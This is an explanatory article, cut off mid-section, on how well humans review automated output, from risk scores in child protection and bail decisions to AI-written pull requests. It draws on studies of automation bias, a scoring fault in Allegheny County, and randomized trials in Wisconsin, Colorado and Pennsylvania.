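# Human review of AI-written code, plans and agent records compared with review of a single risk score

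## What a human reviewer of automated output is asked to do

In human review of automated output, a person examines what a computer system has produced and decides whether to accept it. Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and software companies depend on this review, and a growing number of laws require it. Depending on the workplace, the reviewer may be given a single number or a program, plan or report of any length. Much of the longer output now comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

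When someone calls a child protection hotline about a family, a worker must decide whether to send an investigator. The worker sees a risk score, a single number that estimates how likely a future event is, in this case a child's removal from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on such a tool, reproduces an example of the display. The three children in the example have scores of 16, 15 and 17 on a scale of 1 to 20, and the display shows the highest score most prominently. A plot underneath shows how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. The worker also has a case file, the records and reports about the family that can be read independently of the score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers have the caller's account and hundreds of data elements from administrative records, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The score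 condenses those records, while the worker receives the caller's account separately.

An engineer at a software company might be asked to review a 2,000-line pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody must review before it becomes part of the program, in which an AI agent has written a new feature. The agent has attached a short summary, and the engineer may also be able to open the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Such code is an open-ended artifact, an AI output with no fixed form or length, in which a flaw can be anywhere. Plans, proofs and long reports are also open-ended artifacts.

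On paper, both reviewers have the final say. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when the office's guidelines call for an investigation at a score of 17 and the worker sends nobody. If the engineer accepts a pull request that contains a security hole, that is a false approval, meaning the acceptance of a flawed output.

### Errors of omission and commission

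Psychologists use the term automation bias for following an automated output, or failing to act without one, despite available evidence that this is a mistake. It takes two forms, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. At the hotline, a reviewer risks an omission error when the score is low but the file is full of warning signs, and a commission error when the score is high but the file is reassuring. An engineer who skips a function because an automated scanner did not flag it risks an omission error. An engineer who merges code because the agent's summary reports success, without opening a failing test, would make a commission error.

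Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

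The students relied on the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about four-fifths of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who had the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore raise average performance while its users miss the cases in which it fails, which are the cases an organisation employs a reviewer to catch. The participants were students earning course credit, not pilots, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that a related lapse of monitoring under heavy workload affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

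### Laws that put a person in the loop

Public agencies adopted algorithms to inform decisions on bail, benefits and child protection. Critics pointed to errors and racial bias, and lawmakers responded by requiring a person to oversee the results. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 of these policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely.

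Green's first point is that most research finds people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released, and they often decide more harshly about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. People who are free to disagree with an algorithm therefore won't necessarily do so in the right cases. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

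The second step in Green's argument is that if people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to oversee it mainly makes a flawed algorithm acceptable. An agency can praise the tool as more accurate than its staff and, when someone objects, point to the staff as the safeguard. The staff can also be blamed when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all faulted the investigators. Green finds a similar evasion in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed risk scores in sentencing provided that judges used their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score, but a score that is not allowed to change a sentence cannot improve one.

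One can accept the first step and still resist the second, since a weak check may be better than none. Green does not propose abolishing human oversight, but would require agencies to show evidence, before adoption, that the oversight they plan works, and would give the public the chance to refuse. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, read the evidence more mildly but reached a related conclusion. It argued that oversight sometimes works, so the law should require randomised trials for each high-risk use to find out where.

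The Act as passed does not require such trials of the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, for example in education or criminal proceedings, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety legislation. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in service by then, the final deadline is 2 August 2030.

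Enforcement will be difficult even then. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision rarely proves bias, and that for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been. They also note that Article 14 addresses the company that supplies the system, although the organisation that uses it controls the overseers' workload and training, which also affect automation bias.

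Green's evidence comes largely from predictions about people. The argument relies heavily on the premise that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. This is plausible for the hotline worker but may be false for the engineer, because finding out whether a program works can be much easier than writing it.

### One uncertain claim and many checkable ones

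A risk score can be too high or too low, but nobody can prove a single score wrong at the time of review, because the event it concerns has not yet happened. The later outcome may not show whether the score was right either. If a score corresponds to a 40 percent chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, it is consistent with both a removal and the child still being at home.

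What a probability does claim becomes visible only over many cases. Of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6, Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains, one expects roughly 60 to occur, and of 100 with a prediction of 0.9 roughly 90. Höltgen turns this into a criterion. Write *p* for each prediction, and let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The predictions for a set of *d* events are calibrated when

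*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_d = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_d.

The equation fixes how many events will occur but not which ones. Unhelpful forecasts can also satisfy it easily. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecasts are calibrated overall but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

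A reviewer's calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, an engineer who feels 90 percent sure about each of 100 approvals but turns out to be wrong about 30 of them is badly calibrated, even if each review looks competent.

A person may have no one true risk for the score to match. How often removal occurs among similar families depends on which features count as similar, and each added detail shrinks the comparison group until only the family itself remains. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information behind it, and that no definitive value attaches to a single individual. A hotline worker deciding whether to override the score has information from the call that the algorithm lacks, so the worker can reasonably reach a different estimate even if the score makes perfect use of the records. Dawid advises using the fuller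 information where it is available. Whether workers use it well is an empirical question that inspecting the score of 17 can't settle. A worker can sometimes show that a record the tool relied on was wrong or missing, which discredits the calculation but leaves the family's future as uncertain as before.

An engineer who approves the pull request asserts that its 2,000 lines contain no serious flaw. That is a much bolder claim than an estimate about one family, and a single counterexample refutes it. The engineer may find one immediately, for example by running the program on an empty file and seeing it crash. To find subtler faults, the engineer needs to compare the artifact with a specification, a statement of what it must do or prove. Given a specification, a computer can do part of the work by running an executable check, such as a test or a proof checker, so that nobody has to read every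 line.

Whether people can check an AI's answer may explain a good deal of what happens when they work with AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if the system reports only that a maze has a way through, the person must either solve the maze or trust the answer, but if it also draws the path, the person can trace it. Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, and in all five people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Only three of the other 24, which included predictions of reoffending, showed such a gain, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence level without an explanation also produced it. Fok and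 Weld did the sorting themselves, using published results, so the clean split should be treated with some caution.

In their maze example, finding that a path runs through a wall shows that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has another exit. Similarly, a failed test can demonstrate a flaw in code, but passing shows only that the program handled that one case. A proof checker can cover every case, but only for the property that somebody wrote into the specification. Running tests and proof checkers therefore helps the engineer far more to reject a bad pull request than to approve a good one, and approval still depends heavily on the reviewer's thoroughness.

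Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a reviewer catches any given flaw with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If a pull request has one serious flaw, the reviewer finds it 70 percent of the time. If it has five, the chance of finding them all is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. To have an even chance of finding all five, the reviewer would need to catch each one with a probability of about 0.87. In about two reviews out of three, this reviewer finds three or four of the five flaws, which feels productive but doesn't reveal how many remain.

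Treating the flaws as independent is a simplification, because the same causes affect several flaws at once. A reviewer who is tired, has misread the specification, or trusts the agent will tend to miss many flaws together, and a reviewer who finds one bad error may reread everything else more closely. Both effects raise the chance of catching all five flaws above 17 percent. In the extreme case, where the reviewer catches either everything or nothing, it reaches 70 percent. Unequal difficulty lowers the chance. If the reviewer catches four of the flaws 80 percent of the time each and the fifth only 30 percent of the time, the average is still 70 percent, but the chance of catching all five drops to about 12 percent.

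## Allegheny County: a wrong score beside a correct case file

Until February 2019, a software fault fed incorrect inputs to the risk model used by Allegheny County's child protection hotline. The model miscalculated risk scores thousands of times, so workers often saw the wrong score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the workers did not know about the fault, although they could look up the correct records in another system.

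In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied what hotline workers did with the false scores. The accident gave them a rare chance, because no researcher could ethically show workers false scores about real children deliberately.

### From county records to a score

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county human services department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it. The first version, which ran until November 2018, combined two statistical models. One estimated the probability that a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again in that time. The inputs came from county records on child welfare, jail, juvenile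 probation, behavioural health and public benefits.

The system turned each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, each covering about a twentieth of cases, and displayed only the highest rank that any child received from either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), a report by the tool's developers, gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the worker sees a 15. The worker can't tell from that number alone which child or which outcome it refers to. The first version of the system did not use the allegation as an input.

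Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller reports abuse. For neglect, truancy, parental drug use and similar concerns, the hotline staff decide. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) reports that these discretionary cases made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017. A referral is the case that a call opens, and it can involve several children. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", the office's term for an investigation. The label set only a default, because a worker could still recommend closing the case if a supervisor approved. A score of 18 or more for the risk of another report did not trigger the label.

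### How the scores went wrong

The tool queried the county's databases while the worker handled the call, and some queries wrongly returned zero. For instance, the tool could count a family's earlier contacts with child protection as zero even though the data system still listed them. A few mismatches had more ordinary causes, such as staff later naming a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

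The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct inputs and compared each displayed score with the corrected one. In 2022 they published a longer reanalysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It reported that, of 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was exactly right in 22 percent, too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent, though most of the errors were small.

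### What the workers did

The 2020 analysis covers the tool's first 17 months. It excludes referrals without a displayed score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 referrals contain 27,575 records, one for each child.

The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but among referrals with a corrected removal score of at least 18, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

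Workers also did not follow the display blindly. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals that carried the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. When the corrected removal score called for the label, they investigated about the same share of referrals at every displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

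Investigators' later findings match this pattern. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to accept it for services. In the band from 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. The displayed score could not have directly influenced these decisions because investigators never see it, as Allegheny County DHS explained in a 2024 review of research on such tools.

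These findings conflict with Green's conclusion that people generally can't catch an algorithm's errors, at least where the error makes a family look safer than it is. The workers' evidence also affected which families the county investigated. The 2022 reanalysis estimates that if the county had investigated the highest displayed scores at the same overall rate, it would have investigated 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of other referrals. The workers investigated 62 and 53 percent. That nine-point gap was as wide before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the score from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

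### What the corrected score can prove

The corrected score is what the model would have produced from accurate inputs, and it is still only a prediction. When Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the second version of the model on pairs of children, one later removed from home and one not, it gave the removed child the higher risk about 76 percent of the time. They had published slightly higher figures for the first version, but those were too optimistic because siblings could appear in both the training and the test data.

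Removal is also an imperfect stand-in for harm. The developers concede that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine, so a model may learn to predict what the agency does instead of what happens to children. They used hospital records as an outside check. Children whose referral met the second version's high-risk criteria had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury, which suggests that the score carries some information about danger. The first version's prediction of another report was weaker. A high score could come from a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue, and a worker who disregarded such a score overrode a correct calculation, perhaps for a good reason. The county eventually dropped that model.

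The acceptance rates are better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, but they exist only for families that somebody visited. They can be used to identify needless investigations, but not children who should have been investigated and weren't. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used new reports within 60 days as a rough substitute. The tool was faulty throughout their evaluation period, December 2016 to May 2018, so they measured the combined performance of a miscalculating tool and the people using it. Investigations became more likely to lead to further action or to be followed by a new report, although the gain partly faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate.

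### Correcting the score or disregarding it

The data are not enough to show that the workers noticed the wrong scores and corrected them, partly because the errors were not random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero, so the fault probably affected families with a long history more often. The researchers could partly predict the errors from the features of a case.

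The 2022 reanalysis therefore compared referrals with the same corrected score, while accounting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated referrals as for correctly scored ones. If workers had only undone the error, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Among families that were investigated, the odds that the county offered services or reopened a closed case were about 2.8 times as high for the underestimated group. These families were apparently in more trouble than even their corrected scores reflected. Part of the difference between 60 and 30 percent reflects that extra risk, which workers had to recognise from something other than the display.

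Cheng and Chouldechova measured how much of the difference the recorded facts of a case explain. Across all referrals with the same displayed score, the investigation rate was 27 percentage points higher when the score was too low than when it was correct. The difference fell to 12 points once they accounted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the ages of the people involved and the specific allegations. But a worker reading the file would have relied on many of the same details, so this adjustment may remove some of the behaviour they were trying to measure.

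The workers may also have paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on a family's history and did not account for the context. A worker who ignores a score of 12 will not be misled by a wrong 12, even without suspecting an error. In Allegheny County, the clearest evidence that workers corrected wrong scores comes from scores between 11 and 15, where ignoring the score would produce the same result.

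An agency that wants to know what its reviewers can do needs to know whether the worker caught the mistake or never relied on the number, even though the result for the family is the same. Disregarding a score protects reviewers from being misled by it but also prevents them from learning from it. The rise from 58 to 71 percent suggests that the Allegheny workers learned something from the tool, although most of the referrals in that group lacked the mandatory label they should have had. The researchers suggest that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and that working with the tool may have taught people to look harder at a family's history.

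### Scores that were too high

Workers were much less likely to correct a score that was too high. Outside the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. The test of the mandatory label, where following a wrong score would cause an unnecessary investigation, is weaker than the 2020 percentages suggest. The 2022 reanalysis gives the number of referrals in each group:

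| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed the label from more than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had it, but added it to only 41 that should not. If the earlier figure of 57 percent comes from a similar number of referrals, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the difference between 57 and 66 percent could easily be chance.

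In the reanalysis, workers investigated families with a mistaken label more often, and those investigations less often led to services. The sample was too small to establish either result, but the researchers interpreted them together as a slight tendency towards automation bias when the label appeared. The evidence of error is even weaker for inflated scores without the label. Workers were somewhat more likely to investigate these families than correctly scored ones, but those they investigated were no less likely to need services.

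Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that errors in this direction may be harder to spot, or that workers would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger. A worker also needs only one alarming fact from the file or the call to distrust a low score, but must be satisfied that nothing in hundreds of data elements justifies a high score before distrusting it. If the mandatory label is present, the worker must also persuade a supervisor.

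### Why the review may have worked

The 2020 paper offers three reasons for the workers' success, based on the analysis and conversations with county staff. All three are conjectures, because the researchers could not change one condition and observe its effect.

The first is that the workers could still consult both the caller's account and the original records. They certainly had this access and some time to use it, since taking a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average. Whether they opened the relevant record when it mattered can only be inferred from their decisions. The data can't show whether they learned something from the records or heard it on the phone.

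The second is that many of the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this idea by comparing 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior workers who had only worked with it. (Another 49 temporary staff handled a quarter of the referrals.) In otherwise similar cases, each additional point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 for junior ones, or roughly 15 and 21 percentage points over the whole scale. The junior workers followed the score a little more closely, as expected if they had less practice deciding without it.

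Yet the junior workers compensated for the fault just as well. When a score was too low and the referral did not carry the mandatory label, the probability of an investigation rose by about 14 percentage points for senior workers and 15 for junior ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers therefore probably didn't need experience from before the tool to compensate for its errors. That experience may still have helped indirectly, since the newcomers worked alongside colleagues who knew how to read a file. Nobody has tested what happens after those colleagues leave. The study lacked a good measure of actual maltreatment, so it can't show whether following the score more closely made the junior workers' decisions better or worse.

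The third reason is that the tool displayed a score without an explanation or the inputs. The researchers suggest that if the screen had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed that the list showed no history for a family with a thick file, and the county might have found the fault sooner. But they also suggest that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file, which would have made them more likely to miss children whose scores were too low.

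The lack of an explanation also caused problems. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes earlier research in which Allegheny screeners had received minimal information about the tool and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. According to Allegheny County DHS, some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores. Some also felt pressure to follow its recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. This distrust may have protected families from wrong scores, but it would also have made workers slower to act on correct ones.

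### Evidence independent of the output

Of the three conjectures, access to other evidence has the most support, because junior and senior workers both had it and both compensated for low scores. During the fault, each additional point on the display was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. After the repair, the rise was about 1.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the conjecture, since one would expect a stronger association if workers had been responding to the families' actual circumstances all along and the display now reflected those circumstances more accurately. The county had also introduced the second version of the tool by then, so the repair may not explain the whole change.

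A second source of evidence helps a reviewer only if it does not share the errors of the first. The county was lucky that the fault lay between the databases and the model, so it corrupted the score but left the file intact. If a clerk had instead entered another person's jail record under a parent's name, the score and the file would have agreed and both been wrong. Only the caller's account, or a question to the family, could then have exposed the mistake. An explanation generated from the model's inputs would not have been independent evidence during the fault either. It would have listed the same false zeros, which a worker could have recognised only by comparing the list with the file.

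The second version of the county's score is less separate from the rest of the evidence because it uses the caller's allegations, which workers also consider in forming their own judgment. The defaults have changed too. In 2016 and 2017, no default encouraged workers to close a case with a low score. By the time of the 2024 review, if every child in a referral was at least seven and the score was from 1 to 12, the software displayed "low-risk protocol" instead of a number and defaulted to closing the case. Supervisors could override this, and they regularly overrode the tool's defaults. If the same fault occurred under the newer rules, the software would recommend against investigating some families whose risk it had underestimated, and the earlier results can't show how often workers would reject that recommendation.

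An engineer reviewing a pull request often starts without an independent record like the case file. The agent's summary and code come from the same process, so if the agent misunderstood the task, the two can agree and both be wrong. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code can share the mistake. The engineer may have to produce independent evidence, for example by going back to the original request and running the program on inputs that the agent did not choose.

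## Randomized trials of risk scores in child protection and bail hearings

The hotline workers in Allegheny County often compensated for wrong scores, but that doesn't show whether people decide better with a working score than without one, or better than the score alone would. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence on these questions because staff, caseloads and the tool itself can change between the two periods. Several research teams have instead shown the score in a random selection of cases and withheld it in the rest.

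### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Correct decisions are hard to count, even in a randomized trial. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either demands cash bail, a deposit the arrested person must pay to go free, or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The records show a mistake if police arrest someone for a new crime after the judge accepts a signature bond, but not if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, because nobody sees what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so a judge who demanded cash bail from almost everyone would have very few visible failures.

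Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare two ways of deciding without knowing how defendants who were required to post bail would have behaved under a signature bond. In an invented example, 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation only for the second. The number who would not be arrested again if released on a signature bond is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, say 700. The judge releases 560 of these people on signature bonds in the first group and 540 in the second. Both figures can be counted from the records, as signature bonds with no later arrest. The judge therefore demanded unnecessary bail from about 140 people in the first group and 160 in the second. The difference of 20 would be the same if the unknown number were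 650 or 800.

Suppose also that police rearrest 150 people with signature bonds in the first group and 140 in the second. The recommendation has then prevented ten bad releases at the price of 20 unnecessary bail demands. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two errors:

cost = (share released and rearrested) + *ℓ* × (share given unnecessary bail).

Here *ℓ* is the harm of an unnecessary bail demand relative to the harm of a release followed by a new arrest. The recommendation in the example helps if *ℓ* is below one half but makes matters worse if *ℓ* = 1.

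The measure depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. A bail demand counts as correct whenever the person would have been rearrested without it, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

### A judge who did no better with a recommendation

The Dane County data cover 1,891 first arrests. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to give separate scores for the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with some local information to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw this recommendation in a random half of cases.

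The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible, but still went against it in roughly three cases out of ten. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate at anticipating new crimes, and neither kind of error changed significantly on its own.

The tool never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. Where the tool and the judge agreed, they made the same errors, which cancel out in the comparison. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, the records show whether police arrested the person again. The outcome is missing only where the judge demanded cash bail against the tool's advice, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. When the two disagreed, the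 tool was usually harsher, so the records cover most of the disagreements.

Following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail demands substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly reducing releases followed by a new crime. The judge alone is preferable if an unnecessary bail demand does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, but the evidence did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama3, a language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Llama3 is several generations old, so that result is weak evidence about current models.

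The researchers searched for cases where a recommendation would help the judge and found only a few, involving defendants with high scores on every measure. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. These results come from interim data on a single judge, and the paper presents them as an illustration of its method. They are still evidence that a reviewer's decisions can move closer to the recommendations without becoming more accurate.

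### A voluntary score in Colorado

A larger trial in child protection had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills studied a large Colorado county in which teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The first time a team discussed a household, it was randomly assigned to have a score or not, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported the family again.

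The score again ranged from 1 to 20. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14 percent chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and a score of 20 to a 48 percent chance. Workers could already look up nearly all the records used to calculate the score, and they also had the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use. They did not have to consult the score, but the teams wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available. The teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals whether or not they had the score.

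Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by the children's later health, using statewide hospital records. Hospitals treat an injured child whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the outcome could be observed whatever the decision was. The researchers built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that earlier work links to maltreatment, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. With the score available, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13.

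The size of the effect is uncertain. If the score had no effect, a difference this large in the index would arise 4.6 percent of the time (a *p*-value of 0.046). For injuries alone, the *p*-value is 0.068, and a rough 95 percent range runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. A simple count of visits of any of the six kinds fell by 13 percent, with a *p*-value of 0.100.

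Other results make chance a less likely explanation. All six kinds of visit became less frequent. In 11 percent of the cases assigned to have a score, the system temporarily could not display it, and those children fared about as well as the control group. Children in the top 1 percent overall for harm made up 1.5 percent of the control group and 0.6 percent of the group with scores, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

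The estimated fall in injuries also changed, from 29 percent in the January 2025 version of *Better Together?* to 21 percent in the February 2026 version. The later version leaves out 544 children included in an earlier draft, because their cases went to overflow teams that never used the tool. It also corrects a programming error that had made reductions in health gaps between demographic groups look highly significant. The estimated reductions in these gaps are still large, but they are no longer distinguishable from zero.

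### Better choices at the same investigation rate

The teams investigated families with high and low scores at about the same rate, and the tool barely changed this, so their improvement did not come from sending investigators to high-scoring families. Many of those families already had an open case or a recent investigation, and a long history does not by itself make a new allegation serious.

The teams nevertheless got better at choosing which families to investigate. Random assignment made the two groups of children equally vulnerable at the start, so if the uninvestigated children in one group later turned out healthier, that group's teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. When teams had the score available, the harm index of the children they did not investigate was 0.06 standard deviations lower, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Investigators also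 found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent, although they did not routinely see the scores.

The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations on average across all children, but only three in ten were investigated. If the whole gain came from better-aimed investigations, each one would have had to prevent roughly 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before. That is more than a third of the gap between children placed in foster care during the trial and other children. An improvement this large is possible, but its size is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

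Grimon and Mills think that the score, by summarising a family's history, let the teams spend less effort piecing that history together and more on information the score did not contain, such as what had changed. The teams' discussion notes support this to some extent. When the score was available, the notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The gains were also almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

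These changes in wording are modest, and the researchers grouped the words themselves, based on how they expected the tool to shift attention. In a more neutral test, a program sorted the notes into topics, and the topics predicted whether a team had the score only slightly better than guessing. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about family history.

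### The score without the team

The county could not legally let the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened from the control group. They ranked those children by scores that the teams had not seen and supposed that the county investigated the top 30 percent. Where this rule and the teams agreed, the researchers used the hospital records unchanged. For children whom the teams had investigated but the rule would not, they assumed in the rule's favour that the child would have been no worse off. That left the children whom only the rule would have investigated. For them, the researchers reduced the observed harm *y* by an assumed benefit of investigation, *R*, but never below *H*, the value for a child with none of the six kinds of visit:

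estimated harm = max(*y* − *R*, *H*).

*R* is unknown, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values. If *R* is below one standard deviation, the teams with the score did better than this optimistic estimate for the score alone, but the difference is within the margin of error. Because the estimate's assumptions favour the score, the paper's conclusion that teams with the score would outperform automation is plausible, but the health data do not establish it. Following the rule would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams without a score did, with no sign that those children's health would have benefited more than it did when teams used the score.

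The researchers also considered a less drastic policy of requiring an investigation at the highest scores. In the control group, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was 0.1. These teams still did not investigate many of the families, but they appear to have become better at choosing which ones to investigate. Requiring an investigation would then do little for the additional children it covered, although the comparison rests on a small part of the sample and has a *p*-value of 0.070.

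### More help for the highest scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that randomized access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received the score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, but treated lower-risk children much as before. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

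Baron told the news site StateScoop that the tool nudges supervisors to pay particular attention to a family without prescribing a decision. According to its article *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron regards the fall in later reports as a sign that children were safer. That is a reasonable reading, but reports measure safety less directly than hospital visits do. A rise in foster care placements could reduce reports even if the placements were unnecessary, because the children no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. In Colorado, the number of later reports did not change significantly even though hospital visits fell.

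The Northampton result also makes it harder to check the score's accuracy later. Baron says the model predicts removal from home within two years. If supervisors remove more children because the score is high, the prediction will come true more often, and the tool will look more accurate even though it is no better at predicting danger. A county can avoid this by testing the score on cases where nobody saw it, or against an outcome that its own staff do not decide.

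### Explaining away a disagreement

Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two colleagues analysed transcripts of what caseworkers said when they saw a score, which none of these trials recorded. The transcripts come from 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed during another randomized trial, and cover 207 referrals, some of which had a score. The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. When a score was available, they looked at it only after reaching an initial decision.

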